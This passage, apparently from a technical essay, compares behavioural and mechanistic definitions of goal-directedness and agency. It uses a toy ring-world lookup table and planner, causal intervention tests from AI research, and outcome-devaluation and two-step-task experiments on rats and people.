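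A different commenter pointed out that even if safety depends only on behaviour, something that helps to predict safety may depend on other things. For example, whether a patient has a fever depends only on body temperature. An infection helps to predict a fever, but doctors don't define infection by temperature. Similarly, the commenter said, goal-directedness is a cause of behaviour, so its definition can include facts that behaviour doesn't determine. Shimi accepted this criticism too.

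Ngo also objected to using lookup tables as test cases at all. He doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically without giving them basically the same cognition. An infinite table could in theory match a system's behaviour without sharing its cognition, but he thought it misleading to judge finite systems by infinite ones. Similarly, a rocket engineer needs to be able to say that the engine is longer than a door handle, and the engineer's concept of length isn't flawed just because it fails when both objects travel at the speed of light.

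This objection is stronger for general intelligence than for the ring, where the table is finite, easy to build and scores exactly the same as the planner. For systems in between, its strength depends on how quickly the table grows with the number of situations. Since researchers test their measures mainly on small grids, they can't dismiss the tie as a problem that arises only with infinite tables.

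Ngo also argued that people are much better at reasoning about what a system thinks and wants than at sorting behaviour into abstract categories. His example was the Go program AlphaGo with and without its search. An observer would struggle to distinguish the two versions by their moves, but knowing which is which helps to predict how each will play in new positions. Shimi could accept this, because he also wanted to use internals to predict behaviour. After discussing the exchange with a colleague, he decided that the real disagreement was about whether anyone could extract the relevant facts from behaviour without making assumptions about cognition. One participant thought this was impossible, arguing that any behaviour fits any goal unless the observer adds strong normative assumptions.

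In a later post, Shimi described much of his earlier thinking as confused and restated his position. He argued that researchers need a better account of the range of behaviours that goal-directed systems produce. He was not objecting to attributing cognition to systems, as the intentional stance does, or to using knowledge of their internals. He thought that describing these behaviours would be progress under any definition, because even a definition based on structure would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways. If the behaviours proved impossible to formalize, researchers should try something else. This claim is much weaker than his original one, and a person could accept it and still score the ring's table below the planner.

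### Two senses of "goal-directed"

Mark Xu (2021), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, names each side of this dispute and explains the difference with an analogy to finite automata from computer science. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, changes state after each, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and symbol fix the next state. In a nondeterministic one, they may allow several next states, and the machine accepts if any possible path ends in an accepting state.

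Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, in which each state stands for a set of states the original could be in. The equivalent is often much larger. For example, to accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose third symbol from the end is 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs four states and a deterministic one needs eight. Both accept the same strings, so nobody could tell from a machine's inputs and outputs which kind it is.

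Mark Xu therefore distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic goal-directedness, by analogy with nondeterministic machines. A machine is behaviourally nondeterministic to the extent that describing it as nondeterministic is simpler, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is therefore nondeterministic only in the behavioural sense. Similarly, a system is behaviourally goal-directed if goals predict its actions better than other explanations do, and mechanistically goal-directed if an investigator can separate it into a goal and a process that optimizes for that goal.

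The ring's planner is mechanistically goal-directed because it has a marker on cell 0 and a search procedure that would work just as well if the marker were on another cell. The lookup table has neither. Both programs are behaviourally goal-directed, but only barely, because on such a small ring a goal is less than two bits shorter than the list of moves. Reporting both properties would remove any contradiction, since the programs are equally goal-directed in behaviour but differ in mechanism.

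The relationship between the two properties is partly an empirical question. Mark Xu conjectures that behaviourally goal-directed agents will also be mechanistically goal-directed if their goals are complicated enough and their environments diverse enough. The ring's table is an exception, but the ring meets neither condition. Xu also lists open questions, including how much "cached optimization" a system can store as heuristics, or rules of thumb.

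The post gives the example of a maze-solver that might rely on good heuristics or run a search, with the same behaviour either way. Shimi objected in a comment that the two solvers would behave alike only on the mazes used to train and test them, and that if they agreed in all situations, the internal difference would be irrelevant. Whether the ring's programs agree in all situations depends, as before, on whether a new map counts as an input. If it doesn't, the difference is irrelevant to predicting their moves, though it may still matter to someone who wants to know how the programs choose those moves.

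### Whether any measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither kind of measure is objective. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal an underlying property of the system. Several of their examples alter MacDermott and colleagues' mouse-and-cheese story, and most of these have a counterpart on the ring.

In one example there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as searching. Suppose the planner's goal marker on the ring is set to cell 7, which doesn't exist. Before each move the planner would search its whole map and find no route. Its MEG score for reaching cell 7 would be zero whatever it did next, because no policy could affect the outcome. This again confuses wanting a goal with being able to reach it, but someone who read the planner's code would find the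 marker and the search.

A harder problem, which they call granularity, is how an observer could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The same problem arises in the ring. An agent that wants to reach cell 0 and one that wants to get as far as possible from the border between cells 2 and 3 would make the same four moves. So would one that wants to reach cell 0 within two moves, since no cell is further away than that.

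Inspecting the planner answers some of these questions, because the planner stores a marker for cell 0 and nothing about a border. But if cell 0 contained cheese, we couldn't tell from the marker whether the goal was the cheese or the place. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. They conclude that an agent's goal depends partly on the world outside it.

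Scores also depend on the researcher's choices, such as the length of each run. With runs of two moves, the ring's programs approach a MEG score of 1.04 nats. If each run lasted only one move, the score for the same policy would approach 0.35, because the goal would not help predict the moves from cells 2 and 3, which are too far away.

Once the researcher has stated the goal and the length of a run, anyone who does the calculation gets the same score, so it is not a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed is definite in the same way once someone says whether it is relative to the train or the ground. Some facts about the programs don't depend on these choices. For example, the planner makes six map lookups from cell 2 whichever utility function the researcher uses for scoring. Rajcic and Søgaard have a strong case against a single number for how goal-directed a system is that holds regardless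 of modelling choices, but a weaker one against the claim that the planner searches and the table doesn't.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* rejects observer-relative accounts for a different reason, which is that they would stop agency from being an objective feature of a system. It proposes a condition on internal processing, that an agent must at least be able to change its own rules for transforming inputs as a result of what it has done before. Neither of the ring's programs meets this condition. The table's entries never change, and the planner runs the same search on the same map before every move and then discards the result. An investigator who looks inside the two programs will therefore find a difference in agency only if search is relevant to agency under the theory they use.

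### What agency is and what counts as evidence of it

Much of this dispute confuses what makes something an agent with what would justify believing that it is one. Smoke is good evidence of fire even though fire isn't made of smoke, and behaviour could likewise be good evidence of planning even if planning is an internal process.

Block's argument is about what intelligence is, so it holds even though his machine is physically impossible. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a test such a machine could pass given the physical limits on storing and moving information. His summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), says no more than a few seconds. This doesn't vindicate the definition that Block attacked, but if no physically possible table can hold a long conversation, we can infer from a long conversation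 that the system holding it is not a table.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* considers the further claim that, in the world as we know it, passing the test is enough to justify attributing intelligence. It points out that excluding giant tables doesn't exclude every other way of simulating intelligence without having it. The entry prefers to treat a pass as probabilistic evidence, which grows stronger with longer tests, more tests and more skilful judges. Shieber took a related position in an earlier article. He accepts that passing can't logically guarantee intelligence if intelligence requires something beyond behaviour, but argues that the test can still reveal whether that requirement is met.

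Separating the questions weakens Shimi's original argument, because it used what researchers want to predict to settle what goal-directedness is. Researchers who care only about outcomes can still reasonably define a behavioural property and measure that. Ngo's remarks about AlphaGo still hold as claims about evidence, since knowing how a system chooses its moves can improve predictions about new positions, however goal-directedness is defined.

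MEG measures a property of behaviour, so the ring's two programs should get the same score. Treating their high score as evidence of planning would be a mistake.

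## Changing the environment to see what adapts

The ring's table and planner tie as long as the ring stays the same. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects, so their test is to change those effects and see whether the system adapts. In their view, an agent acts for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit, and it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

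### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues make this precise with structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from other variables and random noise. On the ring, one equation gives the next cell from the current cell and the move. An intervention replaces an equation and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a tester could set the move to + regardless of the policy, or rewrite the equation for the next cell so that a wall blocks the way.

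The model then gets a second layer, in which each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that specifies its equation. The mechanism variable for the move is the policy, and the one for the next cell is the layout of the ring. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses the same two layers. It draws arrows from the other mechanisms to an agent's policy because the agent takes them into account when choosing its policy.

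Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability p = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone changes q to 0.1, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if q stays at 0.9 and p falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually lands on the side it didn't choose. If both change, right is better again.

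The mouse can only adapt to a change it knows about. A pre-policy intervention happens before an agent settles on its policy, so the agent can take it into account, while a post-policy intervention happens afterwards, without the agent's knowledge. A tester could give the mouse a chance to find out about a change by putting it in the grid many times and keeping the change in place until the mouse has learned from it. A change made in a single run after the mouse has finished learning would be post-policy.

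The procedure for identifying agents has three steps:

1. Take each pair of variables, including mechanism variables, and hold all the others fixed. Set the first variable to different values, and draw an arrow from it to the second if the second responds.
2. Test each arrow between two mechanism variables. Call the ordinary variables they govern W and V, with the arrow running from W's mechanism to V's. The arrow is "terminal" if V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.
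3. Label V a decision and W a utility wherever a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the first step finds arrows to the policy from both the iciness and the cheese distribution. The arrow from the iciness isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if its position had no effect on getting the cheese. The arrow from the cheese distribution is terminal, because getting the cheese has no further effects to cut off, and the mouse would stop responding to the cheese's location if its choice no longer affected where it ended up. The procedure therefore labels the choice of direction a decision and getting the cheese a utility, while the mouse's position matters only as a means of getting the cheese.

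Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under several assumptions. Agents must learn of every change in the mechanisms, respond optimally to it, and always break ties in the same way. The tester must be able to impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes. The proof also assumes that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows, so it can't show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent.

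### Closing a passage

Suppose a tester closes the passage between cells 0 and 1, so that a step down from cell 1 leaves the agent in cell 1. The only way to the goal is now up through cell 4. The table below shows the cells each program visits after the start.

| Starting cell | Lookup table | Planner not told | Planner told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stuck in 1 | stuck in 1 | 2, 3, 4, 0 |
| 2 | 1, then stuck | 1, then stuck | 3, 4, 0 |
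| 3 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lookup table reaches the goal from two of the four starting cells. A planner whose map shows the closed passage reaches it from all four. A planner whose map still shows the passage as open does no better than the lookup table. In cell 1 it searches, finds the route that used to work, steps down into the wall and repeats the search.

The informed planner also responds if the tester moves the goal to cell 2 and updates the marker, since it then steps up from cell 1 and down from cell 3. If both moves led to the same cell from everywhere, moving the goal would not change what the planner does, because neither move would be better than the other. The procedure therefore labels the informed planner's moves as decisions and reaching the goal as a utility. It finds no agent in the lookup table, whose moves never respond to anything the tester changes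 about the ring, or in the uninformed planner, even though that program searches before every move.

The tester has to choose the change carefully. The tester would learn nothing from closing the passage between cells 2 and 3, because neither program uses it. Success after the change also doesn't show that a program plans. A program that always steps up reaches the goal from all four cells with the passage closed, without planning or being told anything. It would make the same moves with the passage open, whereas the informed planner would step down from cells 1 and 2 because that is quicker.

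The uninformed planner fails because it lacks information. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, show that this holds more generally. They measure how much the response of one part of a system reveals about whether a random change was made to another part. If the response has two possible values and no randomness, the score is one bit when the change alters the response and zero when it doesn't. They prove that successful regulation requires a positive score when the challenges are unpredictable, need different responses and have no other causal route to the output.

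On the ring, the tester could toss a coin to decide whether to close the passage and then record the move from cell 1. The informed planner steps down when the passage is open and up when it is closed, so it scores one bit. The lookup table and the uninformed planner always step down, so they score zero. Neither can take the shortest route from cell 1 in both cases, however much computation it does. An experiment of this kind must therefore give the system a way to learn of the change. Otherwise, a failure to adapt is weak evidence about whether the system plans.

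### When the change becomes an input

The planner's only input so far has been the number of the current cell, so there is no obvious way to give it information about the passage. The tester could open the program and correct the map entry for stepping down from cell 1. This single edit changes the planner's moves in two cells, which would take two edits in the lookup table. But a tester who can edit the map doesn't need the experiment to find out that the program has one.

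The planner could instead be told of the change through an input, such as a sign that reads "open" or "closed". A lookup table with the same input can match the planner's moves on both rings using eight entries, four for each reading of the sign. The planner could also detect the change itself, by marking a wall on its map whenever a move leaves it where it was. If no other passage might close, a table can copy that behaviour as long as its input includes whether the agent has hit a wall during the run.

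Let m stand for whatever the system learns about the change. The tester is then observing a single policy, π(a | s, m), on a larger set of inputs. A score calculated from this policy still depends only on behaviour, so the proof that such measures can't separate programs with the same policy still applies. The four-entry table and the informed planner get different scores because their policies now differ, but the eight-entry table has the same policy as the informed planner and gets the same score.

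*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) similarly represents an agent's behaviour in changing environments by a "policy oracle", which assigns a policy to each intervention in a given set. The oracle specifies only which policy the agent returns, so the policies could in principle come from a stored list or a search.

An intervention therefore measures how a system's actions depend on information about what those actions do. This dependence is a property of behaviour, but it is more demanding than acting well in an environment that stays the same. It is also better evidence of planning, particularly when the tester chooses the change after the program is finished. If someone had filled in a table's four entries for the closed ring at random, all of them would be right only one time in sixteen, while an informed planner would get them right every time. The evidence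 is much weaker if the table's designer could have foreseen the test. Foreseeing more changes requires a larger table, but a single passage adds only four entries.

A controller can respond to information and still use it badly. LuValle and colleagues construct controllers with identical information profiles, one of which succeeds at its task while the other fails. A simple equivalent in the ring is a program that steps up from cell 1 when the passage is open and down when it is closed. It scores one bit, like the informed planner, but makes the wrong move every time. A test of adaptation towards a goal must therefore check whether the policy changes and in which direction.

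### Frozen policies and the process behind them

Kenton and colleagues apply their criterion to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but a policy that is frozen after training won't generally adapt by itself.

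The frozen ring table is like the thermostat. If someone reran the planner with the passage closed and copied out the answers again, all four entries would be +. The table combined with the copying process adapts, so the combination is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about simple agents, which they think often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Two identical tables can therefore belong to different kinds of system. If a planner produced the table, closing the passage would have changed the entries, but if the same four entries were written by chance, it would not have. Both tables will make the same moves from now on unless someone runs the process again. To predict those moves, an observer needs to know whether the process is still being rerun, not just whether it was run in the past.

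Retraining doesn't require planning. For example, a program could store an estimated value for each move in each cell and choose the move with the higher value, stepping up when the two tie. Each move counts −1, and the estimates start out correct for the open ring. After every move, the program replaces the estimate for that move with −1 plus the best estimate in the cell where it lands.

Suppose this program starts in cell 1 with the passage closed. It tries to step down twice and hits the wall each time, which lowers its estimate for stepping down from −1 to −3. This equals its estimate for stepping up, so it moves to cell 2. The old estimates there still favour stepping down, so it returns to cell 1. On its second attempt it goes all the way round to the goal. It takes eight moves in total, compared with the informed planner's four.

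This program doesn't plan, because it never predicts where a move will lead. But it changes its policy when the effects of its moves change, so a tester who allows repeated runs would classify it as an agent. The same tester would deny agency to a planner that could not update its map. The criterion therefore can't define planning. How quickly a system adapts is a better clue to whether it plans, and devaluation experiments on animals use a similar delay in adapting.

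### Arbitrary variables and yes-or-no answers

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, list several criticisms of it in an appendix. The most serious is that it never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Their own example of a mouse that sees cheese on one side or the other has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, but treats the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. The procedure finds an agent when the model includes mechanism variables and none when it doesn't, although the two models describe essentially the same situation.

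The eight-entry table has the same problem, because the same program can be described in two ways. If the state of the passage counts as an ordinary input, the table has one fixed policy with eight entries. If it counts as a mechanism variable, the table has a four-entry policy that changes when the passage closes, and the procedure can label the table's moves decisions.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize this point. They list four requirements for agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each depends on a choice the observer makes. For adaptation, the observer must decide which changes in behaviour count. A policy that maps states to actions adapts if any change in action counts, but it can also be seen as fixed,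 since the same state always produces the same action.

Kenton and colleagues accept some of this. They say that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on which other variables are in the model, and give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. In a model with all three, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out only accuracy. These classifications are compatible because each describes a different part of the same design process.

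They also offer a way to separate mechanisms from ordinary variables. If the same situation occurs repeatedly, the mechanisms are whatever stays the same from one run to the next, including the policy once learning has settled. This works well for a mouse that learns only between runs, but less well for a planner that hits a wall, corrects its map and changes course within a single run, because the planner's policy for reaching the goal changes as quickly as its position. A tester can avoid much of the arbitrariness by stating in advance which changes are being tested and how the system will learn of them.

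MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas agency seems to come in degrees. One remedy is to make many changes and count how often the system still reaches its goal. On the ring, the tester can close each of the five passages in turn and start each program in each of the four cells, which gives 20 trials per program. The four-entry table and the uninformed planner each reach the goal in 14 trials, and the informed planner reaches it in all 20. This count is graded and easy to calculate, and it shows how much each program depends on the ring staying unchanged. But it can't distinguish the informed planner from a table with entries for every closure.

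*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) changes the criterion by treating utility as a function of a model's variables instead of as one of them. It notes that anything counts as an agent if its utility function is allowed to be constant. By this standard, the frozen table is a perfect agent on the closed ring, because its utility is the same whether or not it reaches the goal. This description makes no false predictions because it is consistent with any behaviour. The tester therefore has to say which goal the system is supposed to have, or at least exclude trivial ones.

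*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' idea but adds two conditions for what it calls functional agency. Besides adapting, a system must generate actions towards an objective and have a model of how actions relate to outcomes. If having a model means storing one, the eight-entry table fails the second condition. A tester who adopts this definition has to look inside the program, because its moves alone can't show that it lacks a stored model.

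### Predicting behaviour after a change

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, calculates how far an observer who can't run the experiment can predict its result from a system's ordinary behaviour. The calculation assumes that the system has learned the true effects of its actions in one environment, knows what has changed, and chooses the action it expects to work best.

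Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, two of which naturally have a certain level of blood pressure. The AI has learned how well each treatment works in this population. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who take a second drug, which gives everyone that level of blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment at that level.

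Two models of the world fit all the existing data. In the first, treatment 1 would work for four of the five types after the change and treatment 0 for one. In the second, treatment 0 would work for four types and treatment 1 for two. An AI would choose treatment 1 if it had learned the first model and treatment 0 if it had learned the second.

The observer can still limit how much better the AI might think one treatment is than the other. Of the two types already seen at that blood pressure, treatment 1 works for both and treatment 0 for one, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population. In the worst case for treatment 1, treatment 0 would work for all three other types and treatment 1 for none, a disadvantage of 0.6, so treatment 1's overall advantage could be as low as −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment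 only if the other treatment's known advantage exceeded the share of patients not yet seen in the new condition.

Uncertainty about the AI's goal widens these limits. Suppose the AI aims at its own notion of health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure is. The limits then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI knows that something has changed but the observer has no information about how it changed, the observer can't rule out anything from past behaviour. Observing the AI in additional environments narrows the range.

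The ring shows why testing in more environments helps. Suppose a planner's map wrongly shows a wall between cells 2 and 3. On the open ring, it makes the same four moves as a planner with a correct map, because neither uses that passage. When it learns that the passage between 0 and 1 is closed, it finds no route from cell 1 or cell 2. An observer who had already watched it with the passage between 1 and 2 closed would have expected this failure, because the planner would have found no route from cell 2 then either, since the only way out was through the imaginary wall.

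Bellot and his co-authors say that they model a system's decisions without claiming anything about its actual cognitive architecture. The limits they derive therefore don't show whether a system contains a planner, and they apply only if the system responds to a change as an informed planner would. For a planner with a correct map, this assumption predicts a step up from cell 1 once the passage closes. The same prediction would be wrong for the four-entry table, even though the table made exactly the same moves as the planner on the open ring.

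## Tests that separate habit from planning in animals and people

Psychologists met this problem in rats long before anyone tried to measure agency in programs. When a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they call the press goal-directed if the rat presses because it expects and wants the food, and a habit if the lever simply triggers the press. A habit is like an entry in the ring's lookup table. "Goal-directed" here describes the mechanism that produces the action, whereas MEG measures goal-directedness in the behaviour itself.

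Both explanations predict the same pressing as long as the food stays attractive. According to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), psychologists made little progress choosing between them until they began changing the value of the food after training.

### Spoiling the reward

This technique is called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. By Nelson's account, each rat earned 50 rewards at one per press and 50 more at an average of one per nine presses. After training, the experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for, by pairing it with an injection that made them ill. They gave a control group an aversion to the free food. They then let the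 rats press the lever again but delivered no food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

The control rats had also been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. Withholding the food during the test matters too, because a rat that pressed and received spoiled food could learn to stop pressing even if it had never stored any information about what pressing led to.

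On the ring, devaluation would keep the layout the same but make cell 0 no longer worth reaching. Removing the goal marker would stop the planner from going there but would not change the lookup table's behaviour.

Adams then tested whether practice turns an action into a habit. As Nelson recounts, he let some rats earn 100 rewards and others 500, at one per press, before giving half of each group an aversion to the food. After 100 rewards, rats with the aversion pressed less than rats without it. After 500, the two pressed about equally. When Adams made the food available again, the heavily trained rats with the aversion pressed less, so they had learned to dislike the food, but their pressing in the earlier test hadn't depended on that dislike.

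Repetition alone doesn't explain why devaluation fails to reduce pressing. Adams gave another group of rats nine sessions of free food with the lever withdrawn, so they received as much food as the heavily trained rats but earned only 100 rewards by pressing. Devaluation didn't reduce their pressing either. Other experimenters found that rats trained on several actions and rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation despite long training.

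An animal can form a habit and still be able to plan. In one experiment that Nelson describes, rats trained for ten days kept pressing after the experimenters changed the rule so that pressing delayed the food. Temporarily inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain, made such rats more sensitive to the new rule. A devaluation test is therefore evidence about which mechanism controls a particular action at a particular time.

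A rat can also fail the test for the same reason as a planner with an outdated map. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. They made half the rats ill straight after the sugar session and the other half six hours later, which was too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats made ill straight after the session performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often.

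In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after being ill also reduced the first action, which had looked like a habit from the earlier result alone. Balleine and colleagues conclude that this action depends on a value the rat has to learn by experience. They attribute the drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which signs of food directly affect how an animal responds. If they are right, devaluation tests can give false evidence of both habit and planning.

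Habits have been harder to produce in laboratory experiments with people. One early experiment found that extra practice made people less sensitive to devaluation, but several later experiments did not, including five reported by de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) describes three more experiments, in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later less likely. People with three days of extra practice reduced their pressing as much as people with less. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests that many apparent habits in such experiments arose because the procedure had not properly devalued the reward.

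### A choice that depends on how the reward came about

Devaluation produces little data, because only the first few responses after the change give a clean test. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which every trial gives some evidence. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to screen *a* 70% of the time and to screen *b* otherwise, and B has the reverse odds. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of paying money, and these chances drift slowly during the experiment.

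The task compares two ways of learning. A model-free learner, like the program that relearned its moves on the closed ring, stores a value for each action and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. A model-based learner is a planner that uses the 70:30 rule to work out which first choice is more likely to lead to the better screen.

Suppose option A leads to screen a 70% of the time and screen b 30% of the time, and option B reverses those odds. Someone chooses A, lands on b and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed it. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to b. If the planner valued both screens at 0.5 and the win raises b to 0.6, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

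| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found both patterns. Overall, people tended to repeat a choice that had led to a reward, but this tendency also depended on whether the transition was common or rare. The model-free effect was clear in 14 people and the planner's in ten, with seven showing both. The researchers then fitted a model that runs both learners and adds up their values:

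Q = w × Q(planner) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

This mixture fitted the choices better than either learner alone. The median weight was 39% on the planner and 61% on the model-free learner. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of value, although researchers had associated it with model-free learning. This activity tended to reflect the planner's values more strongly in people whose choices looked more like planning.

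The weights are easy to over-interpret. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) notes that people who misunderstand the instructions can look model-free. They may be planning with the wrong model. Model-free learning also isn't quite habit in the older sense, because the learner keeps adjusting its values to recent rewards. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026) reports that people who fail to respond to devaluation tend to plan less in the two-step task. This supports the task as a measure of planning, but it doesn't show that the rest of a person's behaviour is habit.

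### A table of where things lead

So far the choice has been between storing actions (or their values) and storing a map. The successor representation stores something in between, a table of which states tend to follow which. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) credits the idea to Peter Dayan and defines each entry as

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s′) ]

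This is the expected number of visits to state s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows some policy. The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. If R(s′) is the reward in state s′, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The table and the rewards are separate, so when a reward moves, the agent can calculate new values at once without relearning the table.

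Suppose an agent wanders the ring at random, with no goal, and learns such a table with γ = 0.5. It keeps one row for each move from each cell, so that it can choose moves without a map, and counts visits starting from the cell where the move lands. The table has 50 entries, five for each of the ten moves. The entry for a given cell is 1.16 if the move lands on that cell, 0.32 if it lands one cell away and 0.11 if it lands two cells away. To reach a goal, the agent compares the goal cell's entries for the two moves it can make and chooses the move with the higher entry. With the goal at cell 0, it makes the same four moves as the lookup table and the planner.

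When the goal moves to cell 2, runs start in cells 0, 1, 3 and 4. The planner, given a new marker and two extra map entries for leaving cell 0, reaches the goal from all four starts, and so does the successor table. In cell 4, for example, the table's entry for cell 2 is 0.32 for stepping down and 0.11 for stepping up, so the table steps down to cell 3 and then to cell 2.

The lookup table never reaches the new goal. It steps down from cell 1 and up from cells 3 and 4, so all its routes end in cell 0, where it has no entry. Adding an entry for cell 0 wouldn't help, because whichever way it stepped, the next move would bring it back to cell 0.

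When the goal is back at cell 0 and the passage between cells 0 and 1 is closed, the successor table does no better than the lookup table. Its stored entries still favour stepping down from cells 1 and 2, so it gets stuck at the wall too. It would have to wander round the altered ring to learn new entries.

| Program | Goal moved to cell 2 | Passage between 0 and 1 closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 of 4 starts | 2 of 4 starts |
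| Successor table from the open ring | 4 of 4 starts | 2 of 4 starts |
| Informed planner | 4 of 4 starts | 4 of 4 starts |

Moving the goal therefore separates the lookup table from the other two programs, and closing the passage separates the planner from the two tables. A tester who only moved the goal could not tell a successor table from a planner. Like a planner, the successor table compares predicted outcomes before it moves, but it reads these predictions from storage and never works out a route.

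Its success also depends on the policy it followed while learning. If it had learned its entries by always taking the shortest route to cell 0 and stopping there, it would have no record of going from cell 4 or cell 0 to cell 2. If the goal then moved to cell 2, both moves from those cells would have an entry of 0, so it would have no basis for choosing between them. This matters for experiments on latent learning, in which an animal explores a maze without reward and later uses what it learned to find food. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the idea to how latent learning depends on how the animal moved while exploring.

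The same pair of changes can be made in an experiment on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) sets out a design with three phases:

1. Participants see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward.
2. They see only the later part of each sequence, starting from the second picture. In one condition the two rewards have changed places. In the other, the third pictures have changed places, and each still brings its original reward.
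3. They choose which of the two opening pictures they would rather start from.

In both conditions, the opening picture that used to be worse is now better, but participants never see the opening pictures during the second phase. A planner can combine what it learned earlier about the first step with the new information and change its preference in both conditions. A model-free learner updates only what it experiences, so it should keep its old preference in both. An agent with a successor table changes its preference when the rewards change places, but not when the pictures do, because its stored entries still connect each opening picture with the old third picture.

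In two studies reported in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to a changed sequence of events, as the successor representation predicts. Neither a pure planner with accurate information nor a purely model-free learner would show this difference. Momennejad and colleagues describe the result as semi-flexible choice and a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit. It also means that sensitivity to devaluation, the traditional evidence that a rat acts for an outcome, doesn't require step-by-step planning, because a successor table would produce it too.

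### Stored responses that imitate planning

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) raises a more general objection to the two-step task. Akam and colleagues simulated several kinds of learner and found that some look like planners on it without predicting where any action leads.

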